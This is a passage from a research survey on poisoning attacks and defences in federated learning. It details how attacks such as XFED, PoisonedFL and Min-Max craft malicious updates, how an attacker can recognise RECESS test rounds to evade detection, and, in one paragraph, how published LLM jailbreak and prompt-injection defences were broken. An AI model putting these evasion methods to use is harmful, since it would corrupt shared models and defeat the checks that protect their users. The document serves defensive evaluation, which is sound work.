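The attack in *XFED* assumes that compromised clients do not communicate with each other, for example because malware has infected each phone separately. Each compromised client trains on its own data to get a clean update and then moves that update in a harmful direction. In the stronger of the attack's two versions, this direction is the exact opposite of the clean update.

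The client calculates how far to move from past changes in the global model. For each parameter, it takes the median of these changes and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which measures how far the changes typically are from their median. The distance is the length of the resulting vector. Suppose a model has one parameter that changed by 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 in successive rounds. The median is 0.6 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, so the client moves by 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.0. If its clean update is 0.7, it sends 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3.

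Each malicious update starts from a different client's clean update, so the malicious updates differ from one another and do not form the tight cluster that colluding clients often produce. But each client needs a series of global models to set the distance, and a phone that takes part once or twice would not have one.

*XFED* and the work by Xie and colleagues both tested PoisonedFL on MNIST, with very different results. The table gives attack impact in percentage points, with Xie and colleagues' figure first and *XFED*'s second. In both, the attacker controlled about a fifth of the clients or slightly less.

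| Attack | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | 0.2 / 7.7 | 0.7 / 6.9 | −0.5 / 8.0 |
| Min-Max | 4.1 / 9.1 | 3.5 / 13.6 | 3.8 / 11.4 |
| Fang attack | 3.9 / 11.9 | 3.5 / 21.3 | 3.7 / 14.3 |
| MPAF | 0.7 / 5.6 | 9.1 / 5.6 | 4.0 / 5.2 |
| PoisonedFL | 73.2 / 4.7 | 86.6 / 14.0 | 81.8 / 8.3 |
| XFED, stronger version | not tested / 12.5 | not tested / 15.2 | not tested / 12.2 |

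PoisonedFL depends on small pushes adding up over many rounds, so the number of rounds may explain much of the difference. Xie and colleagues plotted more than 2,000 rounds of training on MNIST, while *XFED* reports only about 250 for some of its other image tasks. Xie and colleagues also divided MNIST unevenly among the clients, which makes an attack easier, whereas *XFED* used IID data.

In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, LIE, Min-Max and the Fang attack had every honest client's update, but in *XFED* they had only the compromised clients' updates. They still did more damage in *XFED*, so the training set-up must have mattered more than the difference in knowledge. Because these attacks lacked the honest clients' updates in *XFED*, the paper's results do not show that a lone client can beat a full-knowledge attacker. The Fang attacker, which knew the aggregation rule and could pool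 the compromised clients' updates, did more damage than the XFED attack under both the trimmed mean and the median. The XFED attack did better against some other defences. Under FLAME, a defence designed against backdoors, the XFED attack's impact on MNIST was 79.2 points, compared with 34.1 for Min-Max.

These attacks show that an attacker can do severe damage with only the information about honest clients that the global model reveals. They do not show that access to the honest updates is worthless. An attacker who has the updates can always ignore them and run PoisonedFL, so the most damaging attack with full knowledge must be at least as damaging as the best one without it. Where PoisonedFL does more damage than better-informed attacks, those attacks use the extra information poorly, probably because they are planned only one round at a time.

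## The argument for testing against the better-informed attacker

Fang and colleagues, like Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, test defences against attackers that know every honest client's update, although they doubt such attackers matter much in practice. The argument for testing this way is that extra knowledge cannot make the best available attack weaker, so a defence that limits the harm from a well-informed attacker also limits the harm from a poorly informed one. A defender also cannot count on keeping the defence secret, and attackers may get better at estimating what they cannot see.

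### Why extra knowledge cannot weaken the best attack

An attacker's strategy is a method for turning what it knows into the updates its clients send. Let P be the set of strategies open to a partial-knowledge attacker. Let F be the set open to a full-knowledge attacker with the same goal, clients, local data and computing power. A strategy that needs only the global model and the attacker's own data still works for an attacker that also has the honest clients' updates, so every strategy in P is also in F. If H(s, D) is the average harm that strategy s does under defence D, then

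max over s in P of H(s, D) ≤ max over s in F of H(s, D)

because the largest value in a set is at least as large as the largest value in any part of it.

For example, suppose a malicious update does harm equal to its length if the server accepts it, and none otherwise. The server always accepts an update of length 1. It accepts one of length 2 only when the honest updates are widely spread, which happens in half the rounds. An attacker that cannot see the honest updates does an average harm of 1 per round, whether it always sends the short update or always the long one. An attacker that can see them sends the long update when the server will accept it and the short one otherwise, and averages 1.5. Even if it ignored the honest updates, it would still average 1, so it can always do at least as much harm as the attacker that cannot see them.

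The inequality also requires that the attacker can ignore information without penalty. An attacker that waits for the honest updates may miss the server's deadline, but it can choose not to wait. The defence D must also be the same on both sides of the inequality. In some games, extra information hurts a player because opponents who know about it change their play, but this cannot happen if the server has fixed D in advance.

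Researchers who study adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a trained model err) make the same argument. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box one and conclude that attacks should do better in the white-box setting.

### From the stronger attacker to the weaker one

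If no full-knowledge strategy can lower the model's accuracy by more than 5 points, no partial-knowledge strategy can either. Kairouz and colleagues similarly claim that an effective defence against white-box model poisoning, in which the attacker can read the global model, would necessarily stop any black-box or data-poisoning attack too. Their claim covers data poisoning because they treat it as a special case of model poisoning.

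The same bound covers accidents, because a malicious client could send any bad update that a broken sensor or a bug in a phone's software produces. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give this as a reason to study worst cases even where nobody expects an attack. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an adversary looks for it deliberately.

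However, a defence that fails against a full-knowledge attacker may still work against a partial-knowledge one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises this possibility for adversarial-example defences that adaptive white-box attacks had broken. The ranking of two defences can also change with the attacker. The table gives invented figures for the worst possible harm, in points of accuracy.

| Defence | Full-knowledge attacker | Partial-knowledge attacker |
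|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 15 | 4 |

Both rows satisfy the inequality. A test against the full-knowledge attacker favours A, but an operator who faces only partial-knowledge attackers would do better with B. The inclusion argument therefore supports using the full-knowledge attacker to establish a guarantee, but not to choose between defences that offer different guarantees.

Carlini and colleagues say that anyone testing a defence should stay within the threat model its designers stated. If the designers claimed protection only against partial-knowledge attackers, a successful full-knowledge attack shows a limit on the defence's usefulness but does not refute their claim.

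### What a defender can keep secret

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should not rely on secrecy to keep attackers poorly informed, because it is unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even in a black-box threat model. They base this on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows its design.

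In federated learning, an attacker could plausibly know the aggregation rule. Some providers may publish their rules, employees can leak a secret one, and attackers can try the few rules in common use.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrets, such as encryption keys. Carlini and colleagues say that a legitimate secret should generally be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker who can query the system should be unable to extract it. The table applies these two conditions to federated learning. Its entries are inferences from how the rules work, not experimental findings.

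| Possible secret | Easy to replace? | Can an attacker work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregation rule | No, if few alternatives suit the task | Often, from published code or by guessing |
| The norm-bounding threshold | Yes | Perhaps, by sending updates of different lengths and watching the model |
| A random sample that the server draws afresh each round | Yes | No, but it may know how the server draws the sample |
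| A private dataset on the server | No, if the data are hard to collect | Perhaps partly, from changes in the model |
| The honest clients' updates | They change every round, but the server does not choose them | The average and spread roughly, but not the exact values |

Kerckhoffs's principle supports assuming that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, but not that it knows the honest updates, because those are not part of the system's design. Athalye and colleagues similarly define a white-box attacker as one that knows the model and the defence, including the distribution of any random numbers the defence uses, but not the numbers themselves. The closest equivalent in poisoning is an attacker that knows the aggregation rule and the distribution of honest updates, but not the updates in the current round. When data are IID, a partial-knowledge attacker that controls a few dozen clients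 and knows the rule comes close to this.

A defence can legitimately keep its fresh randomness secret, but this does not guarantee security. *FL-WBC* (2021) presents a defence that honest clients apply during their own training, and claims that no effective attack can adapt to it, mainly because it uses an unpredictable random matrix. The designers of an image defence that randomly resized and padded its input made a similar claim, and said that an attack covering more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues needed only the distribution of those choices to find changes to images that worked across the whole range and reduced the model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Unpredictability alone is therefore not enough to establish *FL-WBC*'s claim, although this result does not show that its defence is insecure.

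### Better attacks with the same knowledge

A defence may work only because current attackers make poor use of what they know. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR10 experiments with attackers who had no access to honest updates, the Fang attack lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 11.8 points and LIE by 30.0, while their own newer attacks lowered it by about 45. A test that used only the two older attacks would have badly underestimated the danger from such attackers.

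That improvement came from a better choice of direction and scale, but attackers' estimates have improved too. Attackers can now fill fake clients with synthetic data, for example, or forecast the next global model from earlier ones. They can also improve their attacks through coordination. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious server directs the compromised clients and adapts their updates during training. The paper reports that the attack bypassed several recent defences and cut accuracy from over 90% to below 10%.

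The evidence supports not treating today's gap between full-knowledge and partial-knowledge attackers as permanent, but it doesn't establish that the gap will keep shrinking. Full-knowledge attacks can also improve, and better statistics cannot remove the bias of an attacker whose few clients have unusual data.

### What an experiment can establish

The inequality compares the best possible attacks, whereas an experiment tests only a few. If T is the set of full-knowledge attacks in the experiment, then

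max over s in T of H(s, D) ≤ max over s in F of H(s, D)

so the experiment gives only a lower bound on the worst harm. Suppose a defence faces three full-knowledge attacks and loses at most 4 points of accuracy. An untried full-knowledge attack might cost it 40, and so might an untried partial-knowledge one. This is a practical problem, since PoisonedFL has often done more damage than attacks that used every honest update.

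Athalye and colleagues describe an example from image classification. Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with training on adversarial examples, and their own white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy. Images made to fool a different model, without access to the defended one, reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so this was a sign that the white-box attack was poor. Athalye and colleagues built a better one, which reduced accuracy to 30%.

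One way to account for untested attacks is to prove a bound that holds for every possible attack. Blanchard and colleagues do this for Krum by allowing dishonest clients to send any vectors. Such a proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented, but only under its assumptions, and Kairouz and colleagues warn that real learning problems often do not meet the assumptions behind robust aggregation rules. The conclusion may also be weaker than an operator needs. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that earlier rules' convergence guarantees were insufficient, because attacks could still badly reduce the resulting model's accuracy.

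Without a suitable proof, the best evidence for a defence comes from people trying hard to break it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works. They want designers to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete, and consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) similarly lists testing only against simple attacks as a common pitfall in federated learning, and recommends using both attacks tailored to the defence and the strongest existing ones.

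Weak attacks are useful as a check on strong ones. Carlini and colleagues advise running black-box attacks alongside white-box ones and investigating any case where only the black-box attack succeeds. In a poisoning experiment, a full-knowledge attacker can also run every partial-knowledge attack, so the reported worst case for full knowledge should be the greatest harm from any attack in the experiment, including attacks that don't use the honest participants' updates.

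Their other checks also have equivalents in poisoning. An attacker that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a failure means something is wrong with the attack. Similarly, no robust rule can withstand a dishonest majority of clients. If an attack with 60% of the clients leaves the model almost unharmed, the most likely explanation is a badly designed attack. Harm should also rise, or at least not fall, as the attacker gains clients, since the added clients could behave as honestly as the ones they replaced.

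### Attackers that cannot be ranked

The inclusion argument compares attackers that differ only in knowledge. Real attackers may differ in other ways too, and the one that knows less may control more clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two attackers of practical interest. One can only alter training data and knows neither the global model's parameters nor its outputs. The other breaks into devices, reads the model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and writes its own updates. Breaking into devices is so expensive that they estimate this attacker controls at most about 0.01% of all clients.

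Suppose a million phones take part and the server uses norm bounding with a threshold of τ. An attacker with a fraction f of the clients can shift the average by at most about fτ in a typical round, whatever it knows. An attacker that has broken into 100 phones is limited to 0.0001τ. An attacker that has added 20,000 fake clients knows nothing about the honest updates but can shift the average by almost 0.02τ, about 200 times as far. It could use that advantage even with a method such as MPAF, which doesn't need knowledge of the honest updates, so a defence that is safe against the first attacker may fail against the second.

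If one attacker knows more and the other controls more clients, the defender can test against a combined attacker with the knowledge of the first and as many clients as the second. The combined attacker can use any strategy available to either, so a bound on the harm it can do covers both. But it may be far stronger than either, so a defence that fails against it might still withstand each of the original two. In that case the defender has to test against the two separately. The defender can skip the test for an attacker only if another attacker in the evaluation has at least as much knowledge, at least as many clients and at least as much control over them.

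### Different goals

A defence against untargeted attacks may also fail to stop backdoors. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 50 of which show green cars. A backdoor that makes the model classify all 50 as birds lowers its accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A defence that guarantees accuracy will fall by no more than one point would permit this, even though the attack fully succeeded. Kairouz and colleagues observe that defences against untargeted attacks often fail against targeted ones.

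For adversarial examples, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a model robust to untargeted attacks is also robust to targeted ones. An untargeted attack on an image succeeds if it causes any error, including one the attacker chose. In poisoning, by contrast, an untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy over all inputs, which a backdoor may hardly change.

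The inclusion argument also applies to backdoors if H instead measures the share of chosen inputs that the final model misclassifies in the way the attacker wants. The full-knowledge attacker is again at least as strong as the less-informed one, but the bound on lost accuracy does not apply to backdoors, so the defence needs a second test. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers with full information could easily break every existing backdoor defence in its evaluation.

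### The precedent from adversarial examples

Much of the support for testing against strong attackers comes from the history of defences against adversarial examples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in 2017. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods worked against white-box attackers, and none offered a formal proof.

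Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. An attacker normally uses the model's gradient to find small changes to an image that increase the model's error. These defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, which stopped the standard attacks but didn't remove the underlying errors. Athalye and colleagues got around this by, for example, replacing an awkward step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. They broke six of the defences completely and the seventh partly.

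According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, even though the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences.

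The same thing happened with defences for large language models, which are meant to stop users from eliciting harmful answers or outsiders from planting malicious instructions in text the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The tests included a competition with more than 500 people.

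Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so their results may not hold for defences in general. Two of the nine defences from 2018 held up, and both trained the model on adversarial examples. The better one classified 47% of attacked CIFAR10 images correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that adversarial training remains effective but scales poorly to larger models, protects only against the kinds of attack used in training, and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

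### How far the precedent applies to poisoning

The defender in federated learning also moves first, so an attacker can study a published rule and design updates to get past it. A designer who tests only stock attacks can easily overestimate the rule's strength. Nasr and colleagues list poisoning defences among the areas where simple attacks have repeatedly broken published methods. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own tests with IID data, the most damaging attack on their DnC rule was the one they had designed against it.

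The precedent is weaker evidence for giving the attacker access to every honest update. The defences that Athalye and Tramèr and their colleagues broke had already been tested against white-box attackers, but the attacks used in those tests were too poorly suited to the defences to reveal their weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues also do not always require full access. They say a convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. An ordinary malicious client that knows the aggregation rule already has more than this.

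The information is also harder to get. Someone who steals a trained image classifier can use the copy for as long as its owner runs the same model, but a poisoner has to intercept new honest updates in every round before the round closes.

A poisoner also has fewer chances to correct mistakes than an attacker with a copy of an image classifier, who can try thousands of altered images in private and use only one that works. A poisoner can practice on a simulated group of clients, but the real training happens once. Even a full-knowledge attacker knows only the current round's honest updates and cannot be sure how the model will respond to the attack over the next hundred rounds.

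Time limits also matter more. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if an attacker can overcome it by running a cluster of graphics processors for 24 hours. That standard is reasonable for an attacker that can prepare its input at leisure, but a poisoner cannot use a day-long search based on the current round's updates when rounds last only minutes. The attacker could still spend a day in advance choosing a harmful direction in simulation.

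Finally, a new poisoning attack cannot affect training that has already ended, whereas adversarial examples invented after a model's release can still fool it. The prospect of better poisoning attacks therefore matters less for a hospital consortium that trains one model over a month than for a keyboard service that trains continually for years.

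## How published defences have been tested

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, Yan and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues each designed a defence and tested it against an attacker that sees every honest update. Each group also designed attacks specifically against its own defence. In all three sets of experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious by default. These papers are only examples and don't show how common such tests are. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, that designers typically test defences in isolation and against a limited range of attacks.

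### Attacks designed for one defence

Testing a defence with an attack that doesn't suit it can give a very misleading result. Fang and colleagues proposed a defence in which the server combines the updates with a robust rule twice for each update, once with it and once without it, and compares the errors of the two resulting models. The server then discards the updates that seem to do the most harm. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the version that uses the trimmed mean, the Fang attack lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 14.8 points across five tasks.

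They then designed an attack for this defence, in which the malicious clients send enormous updates. The robust rule screens these out, so leaving one out beforehand produces almost the same model, and every update gets a similar score. The server can't tell which updates to discard and lets some of the enormous ones through. This attack lowered accuracy by 56 to 89 points, roughly to random guessing on every task. The attacker needed to know the defence, but seeing the honest updates added at most 0.3 points to the drop in accuracy.

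Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), looks for the direction in which the updates differ most. The server picks a random subset of the parameters (10,000 in the experiments), computes the mean μ of the updates on that subset, and finds the direction v along which they vary most. Each client's score is

sᵢ = ((Δᵢ − μ) · v)²

The server discards the updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. The reasoning is that malicious updates can shift the average far only if they differ from the honest ones in some common direction, which makes that direction stand out. For example, if the model has a single parameter and the updates are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and −2, the mean is 0.48. Each update's score is then its squared distance from the mean, so −2 scores 6.15 and the others score at most 0.85.

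The adaptive attack on DnC starts from the mean of the honest updates and searches for the largest harmful change that still passes the filter. The attacker knows the algorithm and every honest update, but not which parameters the server will sample. The table shows the largest attack impact, in percentage points, on tasks with IID data. The "best earlier rule" is the one that kept the highest accuracy under the attack that damaged it most.

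| Task | Best earlier rule | DnC, attacks designed for other rules | DnC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, AlexNet | 36.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR10, VGG11 | 32.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR10, AlexNet, 10 of 50 clients per round | 14.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR10, VGG11, 10 of 50 clients per round | 8.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

The adaptive attack did the most damage to DnC on every task. Without it, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr would have reported a worst case of 0.6 points instead of 3.4 for AlexNet with ten clients per round. Even so, DnC did much better than the earlier rules on CIFAR10. DnC had an advantage in these tests because the server was given the number of malicious clients and discarded exactly that many updates.

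Yan and colleagues got worse results for DnC, also training AlexNet on CIFAR10 with 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious. A tailored attack with full knowledge lowered DnC's accuracy by 18.0 points, about three times the 6.1 points lost to the adaptive attack in the original paper. Although they describe their results for existing defences as consistent with the original claims, this one is not. The difference may come from how they tailored the attack or set up DnC, but it suggests that 6.1 points is not a reliable upper limit on the loss.

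### Testing with and without the honest updates

DnC's results on IID data all come from full-knowledge attackers, so they don't show how much that knowledge helped. On FEMNIST, the non-IID handwriting dataset, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested both kinds of attacker. The most damaging attack with full knowledge was Min-Sum, a relative of Min-Max that limits the sum of the malicious update's squared distances from the honest ones. It lowered accuracy by 79.3 points, from 86.6% to 7.3%. When attackers couldn't see the honest updates, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 12.7 points.

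The gap between white-box and black-box attackers against DnC on FEMNIST is far larger than in most comparisons of the two. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates on FEMNIST do not point in a single direction, so DnC cannot reliably pick out malicious ones. An attacker that sees all the honest updates can probably hide in their natural variation, while one that sees updates from only a dozen or so writers knows little about that variation.

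They consider the partial-knowledge attacker more practical and emphasise that DnC mitigates its attacks. With 73.9% accuracy under the worst of these attacks, DnC did better than any earlier rule. (The paper gives 66.4%, for Krum, as the best earlier figure. According to its own table of results, however, Min-Sum reduced Krum to 61.3%, and the best earlier rule was the trimmed mean at 61.5%.)

Yan and colleagues compared both attackers across several defences, including their own, RECESS. In a test round, the server takes each client's previous update, shortens it, slightly changes its direction and sends it back as if it were the combined update. An honest client should respond with an update that still points towards what suits its data. Yan and colleagues expect a malicious client's response to change more erratically, because the attacker calculates it from other clients' updates. If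 S is the cosine similarity between the test and the response (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) and L is the length of the response, the client's abnormality is

α = −S · L if S is negative, and α = −S / L otherwise

A response of length 2 has an abnormality of 1.0 if S is −0.5, and −0.25 if S is 0.5. Each client starts with a trust score of 1, and the server subtracts 0.1 × α after a test, although it delays any increase until the client has behaved well for some time. It excludes a client whose score reaches zero and weights the others in proportion to e raised to the power of their score. An update from a malicious client with a score of 0.1 still counts for about 41% as much as one from an honest client with a score of 1. The weighting alone therefore offers only modest protection, and most of the protection must come from excluding clients.

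The table shows the largest impact of five attacks in these experiments, first with full knowledge and then with partial knowledge. In the FLTrust defence, the server compares updates with one it computes from its own small dataset.

| Dataset | DnC | FLTrust | RECESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 / 1.6 | 6.5 / 3.2 | 1.1 / 1.1 |
| CIFAR10 | 18.0 / 7.3 | 17.1 / 12.5 | 5.1 / 3.8 |
| Purchase | 3.5 / 2.4 | 7.5 / 2.9 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
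| FEMNIST | 75.1 / 11.7 | 10.9 / 13.9 | 2.7 / 4.9 |

The FEMNIST results for DnC closely match those in the original paper. On this dataset, the choice of attacker reversed the ranking of DnC and FLTrust. FLTrust was far safer against a full-knowledge attacker, but DnC was slightly safer against a partial-knowledge one.

On FEMNIST, RECESS lost 4.9 points of accuracy to the attacker that knew less and 2.7 to the one with full knowledge. A full-knowledge attacker could have used the same attack as the weaker one, so RECESS's worst-case loss is at least 4.9 points. Some of the other reversals are much larger. On CIFAR10 under Krum, LIE left the model with 50.6% accuracy when the attacker knew the honest updates and 31.4% when it did not. Yan and colleagues averaged their results over several runs but do not say how many, so chance may explain some of these differences.

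### Recognising a test

A malicious client that knows about RECESS can try to behave honestly whenever the server tests it. In Yan and colleagues' adaptive attack, the attacker estimates the combined update from its own clients' clean updates. It then checks whether what the server sent is closer to this estimate or to the update it submitted in the previous round. The server builds each test from the client's previous update, so a close match with that update suggests a test.

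The printed rule has the attacker poison when it finds such a match and stop otherwise, which is the wrong way round. The results suggest that the experiment used the correct rule, since the adaptive attack did much more damage than the ordinary one. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on FEMNIST for different numbers of tests. Without an attack, accuracy was about 82% for every number of tests.

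| Tests | Full knowledge, ordinary attack | Full knowledge, adaptive attack | Partial knowledge, ordinary attack | Partial knowledge, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.8 | 24.8 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 79.8 | 34.6 | 79.4 | 64.8 |
| 50 | 80.5 | 68.5 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| 100 | 81.1 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| 200 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attack has little effect on final accuracy, which is true when RECESS uses 100 or 200 tests. However, their main experiments appear to have used ten, which they describe as enough for most cases. With ten tests, a full-knowledge attacker that knew about RECESS reduced accuracy to 34.6%, whereas the ordinary attack left it at 79.8%. An attacker that knew about RECESS but lacked the honest participants' updates reduced accuracy only to 64.8%.

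The server does not improve the model in a test round, so more frequent testing leaves fewer rounds for training. On FEMNIST, 200 tests would take up about 13% of the 1,500 rounds. The adaptive attack combines its evasion with the Fang attack, which is older than Min-Max and the tailored attack, so a stronger version might require even more tests.

RECESS's reasoning may not apply to every attack. Yan and colleagues prove that malicious updates vary more than honest ones, but the proof assumes an attacker that calculates its update from the honest ones, as the Fang attacker does. PoisonedFL, which Xie and colleagues published later, gives each parameter's malicious change the same sign throughout training. A PoisonedFL attacker's response to a test would probably point in a similar direction to its previous update, which RECESS treats as evidence of honesty.

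The server also needs repeated updates from the same client. Yan and colleagues argue that attackers cannot spend time building up trust because real clients often take part only once. But if a client takes part only once, the server has no previous update to use in a test and no time to lower the client's trust score.

An attack that scaled up backdoored updates succeeded every time against the standard version of RECESS, which uses a weighted average, on both MNIST and CIFAR10. The attack never succeeded when Yan and colleagues replaced the weighted average with the median. But their main tests against untargeted attacks used the weighted average, so the results do not show that one version of RECESS can withstand both kinds of attack.

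### A strong attacker with an easily detected attack

FedReview, the defence by Zheng and colleagues, asks other clients to judge the updates. In each round, the server sends all the updates to a random group of clients that did not submit any. Each of these reviewers adds every update to the global model in turn, measures the resulting loss (a measure of the model's error) on its own data, and ranks the updates. It also counts as suspicious any update whose loss exceeds

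median loss + k · √(median of (loss − median loss)²)

where k is 1 in the experiments. The server takes the median of the reviewers' counts and discards that many updates, choosing those that received the most votes.

Zheng and colleagues give the attacker the honest updates to evaluate the defence against a strong adversary. They cite the possibility of poorly encrypted traffic, but FedReview's design is a better justification because the server sends individual updates to reviewers, including malicious ones. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and ten reviewers per round, at least one reviewer is malicious in about 90% of rounds. The attacker receives the updates too late to use them in the current round's attack, but can learn from them how much honest updates vary, which could improve its estimates for the next round.

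The main experiments do not make much use of this knowledge. Zheng and colleagues first tried Min-Max and found that it did little harm on two datasets even when the server used plain averaging. They had clients train for five passes over their data in each round, whereas earlier tests mostly used single gradients. When the harmful direction is the reverse of the honest mean b, they show that the Min-Max update simplifies to

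b − γ · b / ‖b‖ = −λ · b, where λ = γ / ‖b‖ − 1

On Purchase, λ stayed between −1 and 2, and an attack needed a λ above 2 to be effective. This makes sense if a fifth of the updates in a round are malicious, because the average is then

0.8 · b − 0.2 · λ · b = (0.8 − 0.2λ) · b

At λ = 2, the model still moves in the right direction, but at 40% of normal speed. It stops at λ = 4 and moves backwards at λ = 5. Under plain averaging, accuracy on Purchase was 62.3% at λ = 3, 18.4% at λ = 4 and 0.35% at λ = 5.

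Zheng and colleagues therefore used this scaling attack for their main comparison. On the four datasets, with λ = 5, FedReview's accuracy was 1.8 to 6.0 points lower than without an attack. Every other defence in the comparison did worse. On Purchase, for example, accuracy was 83.0% with FedReview and 52.1% with the trimmed mean.

The scaling attack uses only the mean of the honest updates, which an attacker can often estimate well from its own clients. Reviewers can also detect it easily, since an update that reverses the honest mean and multiplies it by five should raise the loss sharply. A harder test would use an update whose loss stays just below the reviewers' threshold.

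The adaptive attack comes closer to testing FedReview against an attacker that knows how it works. The attacker uses surrogate reviewers to evaluate candidate updates before sending one. Zheng and colleagues report that FedReview substantially limits this attack, but they give no figures. They also made the attacker's search less precise because the full search was very slow, so the attacker may have missed updates that would have done more damage. The evidence that FedReview works against an attacker with this knowledge is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it works against the scaling attack.

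Malicious reviewers could also do harm by ranking the updates dishonestly, as they did in these experiments. Zheng and colleagues calculate that when 20% of clients are malicious and the server picks at least ten reviewers, honest reviewers equal or outnumber malicious ones more than 99% of the time. But training lasted 100 rounds, and with 100 clients and ten reviewers per round, malicious reviewers have about a one in three chance of holding a majority in at least one round. Honest clients may repair the damage afterwards, particularly if it happens early.

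### The same attacks on seventeen defences

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues lets readers compare defences under common conditions. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences, including DnC but not RECESS or FedReview. Eight of the attacks use model poisoning. The table shows the global model's average accuracy (in per cent) under these eight attacks when each client sends a single gradient per round.

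| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR10, IID | CIFAR10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Norm bounding | 82.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 51.7 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |
| No attack, average over defences | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |

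DnC did almost as well as FLTrust on IID data, but on non-IID CIFAR10 it was barely better than plain averaging, and Multi-Krum was worse. Only FLTrust performed well in all four columns, but the benchmark gave FLTrust's server clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. A server coordinating hospitals might not be able to collect such data, though a keyboard company might.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data, but their results are more encouraging when clients train for several passes before sending an update. In that setting, DnC averaged 75.4% on non-IID CIFAR10, and even Multi-Krum averaged 71.5%. On non-IID MNIST, however, DnC reached only 74.5% and Multi-Krum 47.0%.

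Longer local training did not reliably weaken the Min-Max attack. When clients trained for several passes, the attack did little harm on CIFAR10, as Zheng and colleagues also found, but on non-IID MNIST it reduced average accuracy across the defences from 91.4% to 35.2%. A designer who replaced Min-Max with the scaling attack because Min-Max failed on one dataset could therefore miss a serious weakness on another.

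Some of the least informed attackers did the most damage. On CIFAR10, averaged over all defences and settings, clients that sent random noise reduced accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, while Min-Max, which used every honest update, reduced it only to 65.7%. These averages include defences that large, crude updates can easily overwhelm, so noise may not be the best attack on a strong defence such as DnC.

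The benchmark does not run the same attack with and without knowledge of the honest updates, so it cannot measure how much that knowledge helps the attacker. It also uses stock attacks. The version of the Fang attack that Zhang and colleagues describe targets Krum, and the fifteen attacks do not include the adaptive attack on DnC. That attack did the most damage in DnC's original tests on IID data, so the benchmark may well overstate how safe DnC is on such data.

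## The objection that the strong attacker is unrealistic

In the tests in the previous section, the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients and, in many cases, could read every honest update. Critics consider both assumptions unrealistic. The assumptions are independent, since an attacker could read every update while controlling one client, or control thousands of clients and see only its own data.

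### Two practical attackers

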